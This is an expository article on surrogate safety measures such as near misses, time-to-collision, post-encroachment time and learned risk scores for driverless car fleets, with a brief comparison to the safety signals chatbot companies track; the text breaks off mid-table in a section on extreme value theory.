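# Near-miss and surrogate safety signals in driving fleets and chatbot deployments

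## Why driving fleets and chatbots need signals other than harm

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that operators use to judge risk without waiting for harm to occur. Traffic engineers have used such measures for decades. An engineer who suspects that a junction is dangerous can film it for a week and count how often two vehicles nearly collide, rather than wait several years for enough crashes. Taxi fleets and insurers similarly log hard braking. Companies that run chatbots have begun to track surrogate measures too, including thumbs-down clicks, conversations that users abandon, and messages that an automatic filter flags as dangerous.

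The best-known surrogate is the near miss, an event that caused no harm but could easily have done so if timing, position or response had been slightly different. For example, a lorry that runs a red light one second after a cyclist clears the junction could have killed the cyclist if it had arrived slightly earlier. Many other surrogates don't require a close call, such as a driver's average speed, which may predict crashes even if no moment of the driving came close to one.

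Operators put up with stand-ins because serious harm is rare, and rare events take a very long time to count.

### How many miles without a death

In recent years, about 1.3 people have died in crashes for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless cars, and nobody has yet died in a crash with one. How far must the fleet drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the national one?

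A fleet with a true rate of *r* deaths per mile will have *rn* deaths on average over *n* miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). A clean record is persuasive only if a fleet as dangerous as ordinary traffic would produce one less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3. This is the rule of three, which says that after *n* miles without an event, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. With *r* at 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is roughly 230 million miles.

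A single death raises the requirement to about 365 million miles, and a company that wants to show it is twice as safe as human drivers needs 460 million with no deaths. A small test fleet would take too long to drive that far. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for the UK's transport department, cites an earlier calculation that used a slightly lower US death rate to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Britain's urban roads are safer, so more miles are needed there, about 612 million, which would take 100 vehicles almost 35 years at 20 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet over a thousand years.

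Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now passed the first of these marks, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers covering that distance would have been involved in three or four deaths. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the national average would drive 271 million miles with no deaths about 3% of the time, and with no more than one about 13% of the time, so a single fatal crash would decide whether the result counted as significant. The national rate is also an awkward benchmark for Waymo, whose published comparisons cover city streets but not freeways.

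Less severe harms are easier to count. Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a 95% reduction. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, so the operator of a fleet this size can already learn a good deal from harm itself.

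These results describe past driving, though. The 271 million miles pool several years of software and hardware, and Waymo concedes that splitting them by release would weaken the statistics. A new version starts with zero miles. At five million miles a week, it would need 46 weeks to reach 230 million, by which time the company would probably have replaced it. Every crash in the count has also already happened to someone.

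### Exposure, and the two kinds of indicator

All of these figures are rates, which divide a count of events by exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity the count covers, such as miles driven or conversations held. Without it, a growing fleet can look more dangerous even as each mile gets safer, because more driving brings more crashes. Outsiders often lack exposure data. IIHS, a research institute funded by US motor insurers, found that operators other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, and that no national rule requires them to publish it.

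Even a published mileage total can mislead, because miles on an empty desert highway count the same as miles on a wet city street at night. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) criticized companies for announcing how far their test cars had driven without disclosing the weather, traffic or time of day.

In the summer of 2017, Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND, a non-profit US research organisation that had already published work on automated vehicles, to help it work out how to measure their safety. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) presents the resulting framework, which sorts measurements by setting (simulation, a closed course or public roads), by the vehicle's stage of development, and by type of measure. The division by type, into lagging and leading indicators, has remained in use the longest. Lagging indicators count harm that has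 occurred, such as crashes, injuries, deaths and repair bills. Leading indicators are available before harm occurs. The main argument for using them is that the events they track happen more often than harm does, so a fleet can collect enough for a meaningful comparison at a much lower mileage.

RAND discussed three main candidates. Infractions are breaches of traffic law, and human drivers who fail to yield or who ignore signals later crash more often. Disengagements are switches from automated to human driving during a test. The third candidate, which RAND named "roadmanship", is the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to those others create. It is the most appealing of the three but the hardest to define.

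The framework also requires any measure to be valid (meaning that it tracks safety), reliable, feasible to collect, and hard to manipulate. Disengagement counts are easy to manipulate, because a test driver who knows that the company wants a low number has a reason to leave the automation in control slightly longer than is wise. Infractions don't always track safety, because breaking a traffic law can prevent harm, as when a car crosses a solid white line to avoid a collision.

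Validity matters most, because even an event a thousand times as common as a death is useless as a warning if its frequency is unrelated to that of deaths. It is also the quality on which RAND had the least to offer. RAND assumed that the link between infractions and harm in human drivers would carry over to software, but acknowledged that it might not. Four years later, Perren and colleagues still found no established correlation between leading indicators and harm for automated vehicles, and thought that nobody could establish one before the vehicles were in use.

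### Three tests of a surrogate

Two conditions for a good surrogate come from research on near-crashes, the driving studies' term for near misses in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a crash. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) examined when near-crashes can legitimately be used in place of crashes. It used video and sensor recordings from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which fitted instruments to ordinary people's cars and recorded their usual driving. Near-crashes were ten to fifteen times as common as crashes.

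Guo and colleagues' first condition is that the surrogate and the harm share the same or similar causes. Car-park scrapes are far more common than road deaths, but they come from misjudging a gap at walking pace, whereas speeding, drink and unfastened seat belts contribute to many of the deaths. A fleet that halved its scrapes would therefore learn little about its chance of killing anyone. This is relevant to Waymo's data, because in 41% of the vehicle collisions it reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test for shared causes directly. Instead, they compared how often factors such as drowsiness or an icy road appeared before crashes and before near-crashes, and treated similarity as indirect evidence.

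The second condition is that the surrogate's frequency rises and falls with the harm's frequency across settings. Ideally, the ratio between them stays constant. If near-crashes outnumber crashes by the same factor in rain and in sunshine, then twice as many near-crashes in rain as in sunshine means twice as many crashes. The comparison is biased if that factor changes with the weather, even though both counts may still move in the same direction.

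For an operator who wants to reduce harm, a change that improves the surrogate must also reduce the harm itself. *Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, a talk from the same year (Guo, 2010), listed as a premise that fewer minor events will mean fewer severe ones. Medical researchers have tested premises of this kind in trials, sometimes with terrible results.

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors whose hearts kept producing extra, mistimed beats ran a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppressed those beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It enrolled only patients in whom the drugs worked on the irregular beats, so success on the surrogate was a condition of entry. The investigators randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, or to a placebo.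 After an average of ten months, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The abstract in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* attributes 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group to arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Non-fatal events such as fainting were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so a doctor who watched only for those would have noticed nothing wrong.

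A surrogate can predict an outcome well and still fail when somebody acts on it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a less extreme case from breast cancer. When drug treatment before surgery clears all sign of the tumour, the patient's later risk of relapse or death is less than half that of other patients. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the clearance rate accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on that later risk. One reason is confounding. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, which links the two even where neither causes the other. A treatment can also affect survival without acting through the surrogate, as a toxic drug does.

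Driving fleets have the same problem. Careless drivers brake hard often and crash often, so hard braking predicts crashes. But if a company eliminated hard braking by limiting how sharply its cars can slow down, they would hit more people. Caution about what is ahead can also lead to crashes from behind. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, a 2020 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that automated cars usually stopped when they couldn't interpret a situation, and that more than half of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2018 involved a rear-end collision.

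Some surrogates do pass these tests, and *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives high blood pressure as the accepted example. Large trials showed that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so the makers of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure. But those trials first had to count heart attacks and strokes, because the third test always requires data on the harm itself. Operators use surrogates to avoid collecting that data, but this becomes possible only later, when others reuse the result.

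A signal validated in one setting may be less reliable in another. Buyse and colleagues report that in early trials for advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation between trials in its effect on survival. In later trials, after doctors had gained more drugs to give patients whose cancer had progressed, it explained only 46%. A braking threshold that researchers validated on human drivers may likewise become a poor predictor of crashes when software does the driving.

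### False alarms, missed cases and base rates

A surrogate that passes all three tests will still be wrong about many individual events. A false alarm is a signal without real danger, such as a hard stop for a plastic bag. A missed case is harm that occurs without the signal, such as a crash in which the driver falls asleep and never brakes. Operators can usually reduce one type of error by moving a threshold, but this increases the other. For example, a stricter definition of hard braking excludes stops for plastic bags but also some real emergencies.

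How bad the trade is depends on the base rate, which is the share of all trips or conversations that involve the harm. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate signal produces mostly false alarms, because there are so many harmless cases it can wrongly flag. Someone tracking a trend may be able to tolerate this if the share of false alarms stays steady from month to month. False alarms are much harder to accept when each alarm leads to action against a particular person.

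### What each operator gets to see

A modern vehicle can log nearly everything that these methods call for. Perren and colleagues list acceleration, distance and time to other road users, traffic violations, disengagements, and whether passengers felt safe. The car also records its own collisions, so near misses and harm are in the same dataset and can both be measured per mile driven. Fleet operators still depend on outsiders to learn the outcome of a crash. Waymo requests police reports to establish whether anyone was seriously injured, because its sensors record the impact but not the injuries.

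A chatbot company records what the user typed, what the model answered, the time of each message, any thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the point at which the user stopped. It may also run a safety classifier, a model that scores messages or conversations for signs of danger or misuse. Conversations are plentiful, so the company doesn't have a small fleet's trouble accumulating exposure, but the harm happens outside the chat. A person who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice does so offline, perhaps days later, and the log doesn't record it. If they never open the app again, their absence looks the same as that of a user who got a good answer and had no further questions.

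Chatbot companies also have no routine way to learn that a user has been harmed. Police reports and insurance claims record car crashes, but a doctor or coroner has no standard way to report harm to a chatbot company, and may not know that a chatbot played a part. The company hears about a few cases through complaints, lawsuits, journalists or the police. These cases can show that a kind of harm exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Without that estimate, the company cannot check whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, abandoned sessions or classifier scores rise and fall with harm.

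## Measuring how close two road users came

An engineer can use a record of two vehicles' positions over time to measure how close they came to colliding. The three most common measures are time-to-collision, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, and post-encroachment time. The same encounter can be dangerous by one measure and safe by another, because each leaves out something different.

### Time to collide and room to brake

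J. C. Hayward proposed time-to-collision (TTC) in 1972. It is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. When one car follows another in the same lane,

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed,

where the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. If the follower is no faster than the leader, the two would never meet and TTC is infinite.

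Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) is 20 m behind another travelling at 5 m/s. The gap shrinks by 10 m every second, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2.0 seconds.

That figure doesn't show how hard the driver must brake. Cooper and Ferguson supplied a measure of this in 1976, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). It is the steady braking that would bring the follower down to the leader's speed just before the two touched, on the assumption that the leader keeps its speed and the follower brakes at once:

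DRAC = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap).

Here that is 10² ÷ (2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s², which is well within what a car's brakes can do.

But nobody brakes at once. While the driver is reacting, the gap keeps shrinking, and the braking required becomes

closing speed ÷ (2 × (TTC − reaction time)).

Suppose a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, which gives a time to collision (TTC) of 2.0 seconds. A driver who brakes after 0.5 seconds has 15 m left and needs to slow at 3.3 m/s² to avoid a crash. One who brakes after 1.5 seconds has 5 m left and needs 10 m/s², more than tyres usually allow. If the car can manage 6.8 m/s², the driver has about 1.3 seconds to start braking. The slower driver, braking at that limit, would still hit the car ahead at a relative speed of about 13 mph. The same TTC is therefore routine for a machine that reacts quickly, but a near-crash or worse for a human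 who reacts slowly.

The braking needed also depends on closing speed, even for drivers with identical reactions. At a TTC of 2.0 seconds and a delay of half a second, a car closing at 3 m/s needs only 1 m/s² of braking, whereas one closing at 25 m/s needs more than 8 m/s². A fleet that counts every TTC of two seconds or less records both as the same kind of event.

TTC and DRAC also fail to detect tailgating when both cars travel at the same speed. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s with 10 m between them have an infinite TTC and a DRAC of zero, but they will collide if the leader brakes hard and the follower takes a second to respond. Engineers have devised other measures based on the assumption that the leader is about to brake hard. These flag the tailgater, but they also flag much ordinary motorway traffic.

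### When paths cross

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. The engineer reads both times off the recorded movements, so PET requires no prediction.

For example, suppose a cyclist crossing a junction at 5 m/s has another 10 m to ride before the back wheel clears the path of an approaching car. The car is 36 m from the crossing point and travelling at 12 m/s. If neither changes speed, the cyclist is clear after 2.0 seconds and the car arrives after 3.0, so PET is 1.0 second. TTC is infinite because they are never on a collision course. But if the cyclist had set off 1.5 seconds later, the car would have hit the bicycle.

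PET fails in the opposite situation. If the car and the bicycle are on a collision course and the driver makes an emergency stop a metre short of the bicycle, the car reaches the crossing point only after setting off again. PET may then be several seconds, which looks like a safe margin.

PET also comes too late to help anyone in the encounter. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, notes that nobody can know the observed PET until the second road user has arrived. An operator can count low values but can't use one to trigger the brakes. Engineers instead use a predicted PET, which estimates both times from current speeds, but this again assumes that nobody will speed up, slow down or turn.

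For crossing and turning traffic, a two-dimensional TTC projects the outlines of both vehicles forward and finds the first moment they overlap. In work that Salah and colleagues review, one-dimensional values differed from higher-dimensional ones by roughly 20%, even in encounters with a TTC under 1.5 seconds, a common cut-off for calling an encounter dangerous.

None of these measures covers a driver who falls asleep and runs off an empty road, because they all need a second road user, or at least an object whose position the sensors can track.

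### Finding near misses in sensor logs

A fleet vehicle with cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) records its surroundings many times a second. To find near misses in these recordings, software detects the objects in each frame and links the detections into tracks, one for each road user. It then computes a measure such as time to collision (TTC) for each pair of tracks and keeps the pairs whose value crosses a threshold. A person or another model reviews those pairs.

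Most false near misses come from tracking errors. Suppose a sensor records two cars waiting in a queue, 5 m apart, at ten frames a second. If the software misplaces one car by half a metre towards the other in a single frame, that car seems to be moving at 5 m/s, with a time to collision of about one second. If the software swaps the two cars' labels, the apparent jump is far bigger.

In *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections*, Shang and Li (2026) mounted a lidar above a junction near the City College of New York and trained a detector on 8,000 hand-labelled frames. Although tracking is easier from a fixed sensor than from a moving car, about 43% of the boxes the software tracked over the first 4,000 frames had no matching labelled road user within 1.5 m.

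People then reviewed 26 possible near misses and confirmed one. They judged another borderline and deferred a third until they had better measurements. In the first ten cases, the main fault was broken tracks. In the next ten, it was applying time to collision (TTC) to vehicles that were barely moving or giving way. Later cases involved unstable estimates of a vehicle's size and position, or vehicles in separate lanes. The software changed between rounds, so one in 26 isn't a stable accuracy rate, but it does show that unreviewed counts are unreliable.

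Some of the errors came from the formulas and would have occurred even with perfect tracking. The pipeline calculates TTC as the time until the centres of two road users are closest, whether or not they would touch, so it needs a separate distance check. One car and bicycle on the list had a TTC of 0.46 seconds but never came closer than 5.9 m. The distance check treats each vehicle as a circle at least as wide as the vehicle's diagonal, so the circles for two long trucks in neighbouring lanes can overlap when the trucks themselves don't. One pair of trucks had a calculated clearance of minus 4 m.

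When Shang and Li ran the software over 16,000 frames, it reported 604 near misses. At ten frames a second, the frames cover under 27 minutes of traffic, which works out to one near miss every 2.6 seconds on average. They did not check these events by hand, and they treat the total only as a sign that such encounters recur.

The system did detect a real near miss. A bicycle moved sideways into the path of a heavy vehicle, and time to collision (TTC) fell to 0.62 seconds based on the human labels and 0.55 seconds based on the software's. Measured only along the heavy vehicle's direction of travel, TTC never dropped below about 3.1 seconds, so a system that measured only in that direction would have missed the event.

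Tracking errors can hide real near misses as well as create false ones. Salah and colleagues note that tracks tend to break or swap where two road users are negotiating who goes first, which is where near misses occur. Smoothing the tracks removes false jumps, but too much smoothing can flatten a real swerve.

Sensors on moving cars lose even more information. The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) fitted recorders to more than 3,300 vehicles in six US states between 2010 and 2013, and annotators marked 1,942 crashes and 6,953 near-crashes in the data. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, tried to reconstruct the movements of everyone involved. The radar faced forwards only, and it sometimes lost a vehicle and picked it up again as a new one. They removed events with missing data, events with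 something behind the car, and events in which they couldn't identify the other party. This left 2,481 near-crashes and 110 crashes, about a third of the near-crashes but only 6% of the crashes. Good results on this set therefore mostly show that a measure can recognise near-crashes with something in front of the car.

### Comparing the measures on the same driving

In *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (2021), Lu, He and colleagues at Tongji University and TU Delft tested six measures on the same 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-Car study. Nearly all were near misses that the driver had resolved by braking alone. An algorithm used how hard and how suddenly the driver braked to sort them into 28 high-risk events and 57 milder ones. The researchers then set each measure's threshold so that it caught all 28 high-risk events, and counted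 how many of the milder ones it also flagged.

None of the six measures did better than TTC, which still flagged 50 of the 57 events that were not high-risk. DRAC flagged 52 of them, and the worst measure flagged 55. At best, 36% of the flagged events were high-risk, compared with 33% if all 85 events had been flagged without measuring anything.

One event explains part of this. Two cars were travelling fast at almost the same speed, which is the blind spot described above. To detect this event, Lu and colleagues had to raise the TTC threshold to 4.5 seconds, compared with the usual 1.5 to 3, and lower the DRAC threshold to 0.35 m/s². Their published DRAC formula omits the 2 in the denominator, so the standard form would give half that value.

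The milder events were also near misses, so the test doesn't show how often the measures would raise a false alarm in ordinary driving. It shows that the measures are poor at ranking near misses by severity when they must catch all of the worst ones. Even this result depends on using hard braking as the sign of danger, so a distracted driver who braked gently and was lucky would count as low-risk.

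The six measures differed more in other respects. TTC was by far the quickest to compute, but it was also the most sensitive to random errors in the measured closing speed. A measure that assumes the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as possible, gave its first alarm on average 14.6 seconds before the end of an event, compared with 5.2 for TTC. It also flagged 54 of the 57 milder events, so its alarms came early partly because it gave them nearly all the time.

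In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) defined a standard of danger that doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. For each moment before a crash, they computed whether the car could still have avoided it, given what the other vehicles went on to do. A good measure should give an alarm while the car can still avoid the crash. They applied the test to 5,050 simulated motorway drives, 50 of which ended in a crash.

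Basic time-to-collision (TTC) performed worst of the three measures. It covers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so it missed cars cutting in from the side. It also missed a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where a car entered without giving way. The other two measures gave an alarm 0.5 and 0.7 seconds before that crash became unavoidable. The measure that assumes the other driver will do the worst possible thing detected the most danger in the simulations, but it also gave alarms during harmless overtaking.

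Under this standard, any alarm on a drive without a crash counts as false, because Yan and colleagues found no objective way to define a near miss. A measure that correctly identifies a close call therefore loses marks. The work also assumes perfect sensing, as Yan, Feng and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, a shorter version with a co-author from the US road safety regulator. The New York junction suggests how much this assumption leaves out.

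### Learned risk scores

Researchers have also tried to replace hand-written formulas with scores learned from data. Some earlier models learned from videos of real crashes, which are scarce. Jiao and colleagues trained on normal driving alone. Their model, the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM), learns how much space road users usually leave each other in given conditions, such as a particular combination of speeds and directions. It then scores an encounter by how unusually small the gap is:

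score = log₁₀(ln 0.5 ÷ ln *P*),

where *P* is the probability that a normal encounter in the same conditions has a larger gap. A median gap scores zero. A score of 3 means that only about seven normal encounters in 10,000 are as close.

They trained one version on drone recordings of German motorways, then tested it and four hand-written measures on the 2,591 American crashes and near-crashes and 3,777 stretches of safe driving. For each measure, the table gives the share of alarms that were correct when the measure caught at least 90% of the dangerous events, and the median warning time at the threshold where it was most accurate overall.

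| Measure | Correct alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 81% | 2.6 s |
| Anticipated collision time (gap over closing rate, in any direction) | 80% | 2.8 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 67% | 2.8 s |
| Predicted PET | 64% | 1.7 s |
| Emergency index (how hard the evasive action must be) | 54% | 2.3 s |

GSSM is clearly better than two-dimensional TTC, but on these figures only slightly better than anticipated collision time, a formula that is not learned from data. Its advantage is larger on a measure that summarizes accuracy across all thresholds, where it scored 0.90 against 0.82. Adding data on weather, lighting, road surface and the previous 2.5 seconds of movement improved GSSM further.

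The percentages make every measure look better than it would in ordinary driving, because 41% of the test cases were dangerous. At this setting, GSSM gave a false alarm in roughly 14% of the safe stretches, and two-dimensional TTC did so in about 30%. Each stretch lasted only a few seconds, so even at GSSM's rate a car would raise false alarms all day, and an operator would need a much stricter threshold.

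The way Jiao and colleagues built the test set is also somewhat circular. The SHRP2 records don't identify which nearby vehicle was the dangerous one, so the researchers chose it by a vote among the measures and kept an event only if enough measures agreed. The scoring therefore left out events that were hard for most of the measures. Versions of GSSM outnumbered the four formulas in the vote.

A more basic objection is that unusual driving is not the same as dangerous driving. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that a model like GSSM will give high scores to encounters that are rare but safe, and may overlook common hazards. For example, dangerously short gaps are normal on a motorway where everybody tailgates, so the model may not flag them.

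Their alternative trains a model on pairs of moments, because it is often easy to tell which of two moments was riskier but hard to state the probability of a crash at either one. In a recording that ends in a crash or near-crash, later moments are usually riskier than earlier ones, and moments from such a recording are usually riskier than those from a normal drive. Any encounter also becomes riskier if the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises while all else stays the same. The model gives each moment a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one moment is riskier than the other. Training adjusts the scores to fit the pairs, and another term in the training objective fixes moments of impact at the top of the scale.

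Li and colleagues trained this model on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, then tested it on SHRP2 crashes that were not used in training. With thresholds strict enough that at least 90% of alarms were correct, it gave an average warning of 6.0 seconds, against 2.6 for GSSM, 1.8 for two-dimensional TTC and 0.75 for predicted PET. But when thresholds were set to detect at least 90% of the crashes, the model and GSSM tied, each with about 94% of alarms correct. Two-dimensional TTC could not detect that many crashes at any useful threshold.

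The six-second figure needs some caution because the warning time runs from when the score first crosses the threshold. A model that scores a dangerous recording highly from its first frame is therefore recorded as giving a very early warning. This model was trained to score every moment in a dangerous recording above every moment in a safe one, so it may respond partly to the kind of traffic in which crashes happen, such as dense queues, rather than to a specific collision developing. This could be useful for ranking roads or routes by risk, but it is a weakness when deciding whether a particular encounter was a near miss.

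Combining measures also helped. On the 100-Car data, a weighted mix of GSSM and the emergency index detected at least 90% of dangerous sequences without a false alarm, though the data included only 129 safe sequences. All of these tests used recordings of human drivers, not driving software.

### Human thresholds and automated cars

Counting near misses requires a threshold. For TTC the usual choice is 1.5 seconds, but researchers have used values from 1 second to the 4.5 seconds that Lu and colleagues needed. The case for 1.5 seconds is based on human reaction time. Jiao and colleagues use it as the minimum for a useful warning, and cite findings that drivers typically take 1 to 1.3 seconds to respond to an obstacle.

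An automated car might respond sooner than a human driver, and a 1.5-second threshold would then count some of its routine encounters as near misses. *Investigation of Key Safety Measures for Pre and Post-Deployment* (2025), a US report on automated vehicles, argues against using the same threshold for human and automated drivers. It found that automated cars took an average of 0.95 seconds to respond to the car ahead on freeways and 1.05 seconds on other main roads. With these values as the TTC thresholds, the cars in its data had no conflicts, which the report presents as evidence of their safety.

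The objection is reasonable, but the remedy goes too far. If a hazard appears suddenly and TTC equals the reaction time, the car reaches the obstacle at the moment it starts to brake. The formula for braking after a delay then divides by zero. A threshold set there counts only encounters in which braking could no longer have helped, unless the car was already slowing, and it is no surprise that there were none. To be of use, the threshold has to include time to brake:

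reaction time + closing speed ÷ (2 × maximum braking).

For a car closing at 10 m/s that can brake at 6.8 m/s², the second term is about 0.7 seconds. The threshold is then 1.7 seconds for an automated car that reacts in 0.95 seconds and 2.0 seconds for a human who reacts in 1.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the thresholds fall to 1.2 and 1.5 seconds. The customary threshold of 1.5 seconds therefore suits a human in slow traffic but is too short for either driver when the two road users' speeds differ widely.

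The measured advantage is also smaller than the half-second reaction in the worked encounter implies. An automated car that took 0.95 seconds to react there would need to brake at 4.8 m/s², nearly twice the DRAC value. The report's reaction times also come from cars following traffic normally. A system may respond faster in an emergency, or much more slowly if it fails to recognise what is in front of it.

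Even if an automated car reacts faster than a human driver, the cyclist it passes with a second to spare and the driver behind who has to stop when it stops still have human reactions. An operator that lowers the threshold for its own cars will also report fewer near misses without having changed how they drive. Operators could limit this problem by publishing counts at several thresholds, for automated and human drivers on the same roads, along with the reaction time used to set each threshold. Readers could then see whether the automated cars get into fewer tight situations or merely get out of them faster. They still could not tell from either count how many of those situations end in a crash, because that depends on how often the reaction comes late or not at all.

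## From near-crashes to crash rates

To find out how many close calls occur for each crash, researchers have to record both on the same drives. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study was the first large attempt to do this. A team at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars around Washington, D.C., with radar, accelerometers, GPS and video cameras, and recorded their trips for 12 to 13 months. The radar sat behind plastic number plates, and a smoked cover hid the camera that filmed the driver's face. Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) report in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* that 241 people drove the cars for about two million miles. Nobody gave them special instructions or rode along to observe, and 78 of the cars were privately owned.

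The recordings ran to almost 43,000 hours, too many to watch, so software flagged possible events. It looked for signs such as braking at 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²) or harder, or gentler braking with a time-to-collision (TTC) of four seconds or less. Drivers could also press a button to mark an event. The team set loose thresholds to miss few real events, so reviewers had to check more than 110,000 triggers to confirm about 10,500 events.

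The reviewers counted any contact that measurably transferred energy, at any speed, as a crash. They counted a near-crash when the participant or another road user had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a crash. They found 69 crashes with complete data, 13 more with incomplete data, and 761 near-crashes. Of the 69, 36 were low-force contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported to the police. Only 12 were reported, and five of those involved an injury or an airbag deployment.

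### Guo's test

Guo and colleagues found that the ratio of near-crashes to crashes, which would ideally stay constant, varied widely across driving conditions. There were about 13 near-crashes per crash on dry roads, 7.5 on wet roads and one on snow, though the snow figure is based on four crashes and four near-crashes. The ratio was six in free-flowing traffic and 27 in busier but steady traffic.

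They then measured how far the changing ratio distorts risk estimates by comparing the moments before each event with about 17,000 random six-second clips of ordinary driving. The driver was drowsy in 14 of the 69 crashes but only about 3.5% of the clips, so the odds of drowsiness were roughly seven times as high before a crash. This figure is an odds ratio, and a value of 1 would mean no link. The table compares odds ratios from crashes alone with those from crashes and near-crashes combined, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

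| Condition | Crashes only | Crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.1 (3.9–12.9) | 4.3 (3.5–5.4) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling a phone | 5.6 (2.2–14.0) | 4.3 (3.1–5.9) |
| Wet, icy or snowy road | 3.1 (1.8–5.3) | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) |
| Bad weather | 1.8 (0.9–3.6) | 1.1 (0.9–1.4) |
| Darkness or twilight | 1.4 (0.9–2.3) | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) |

Adding near-crashes lowered all five estimates, probably because a sleepy driver or a slippery road turns more close calls into crashes. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the combined figure as a cautious lower bound, so a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least that dangerous. Near-crashes make up 92% of the combined events and largely determine the result.

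The narrower intervals can mislead because they are centred on a different quantity. For road surface, the combined interval barely overlaps the one from crashes alone. An analyst who saw only the combined result would be confident that a slippery road less than doubles the odds, when the crash data alone suggest that it triples them.

Risk estimates based on near-crashes can also be too high. The estimated risk of steady busy traffic, relative to free-flowing traffic, is about 4.6 times as high when measured by near-crashes as when measured by crashes. One common pattern, catching up with a slower vehicle that holds its speed, produced 155 near-crashes and no crashes. A fleet that moved its cars from busy roads to empty ones could halve its near-crashes without becoming much safer.

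Guo and colleagues also found that each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. But their model does not adjust for mileage, and people who drive more tend to have more of both. The same problem affects the almost perfect straight-line relationship they report between near-crash and crash counts across weather and road-surface categories. Most driving is in clear weather on dry roads, so both counts are bound to be highest there.

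### Extending the curve to contact

An engineer who estimates crashes by multiplying near-crashes by a ratio needs crash data to establish the ratio. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the chance of a flood worse than any on record, lets the engineer estimate a crash rate from close encounters alone. The engineer divides a recording into equal periods, takes the closest encounter from each, fits a curve to those values, and extends the curve to the point where the road users touch.

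The theory supplies the family of curves. If each period contains many encounters, then under broad conditions the most extreme values approximately follow a generalised extreme value distribution, whatever the distribution of the ordinary ones. The formula is for maxima, so the engineer puts a minus sign in front of the measure. The closest encounter then has the largest value, and contact is at zero. The chance that a period's closest encounter stays below *x* is

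G(*x*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ) ÷ σ]^(−1/ξ)).

The location μ sets where the values cluster, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail decays. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ) ÷ σ)). The chance of contact in a period is 1 − G(0).

Suppose an engineer films a junction and takes the lowest post-encroachment time (PET) from each hour. The fitted curve for negated PET has a location of −2.0 seconds and a scale of 0.4 seconds. Contact means a PET of zero, which is 2.0 ÷ 0.4 = 5 scale units above the location. With a shape of −0.1, the square bracket equals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Raising that to the tenth power gives a chance of contact of about 0.001, or 0.1%, an hour. The table shows how the answer changes with the shape, assuming ten similar hours of traffic every day.

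| Shape | Chance of contact per hour | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 25 |
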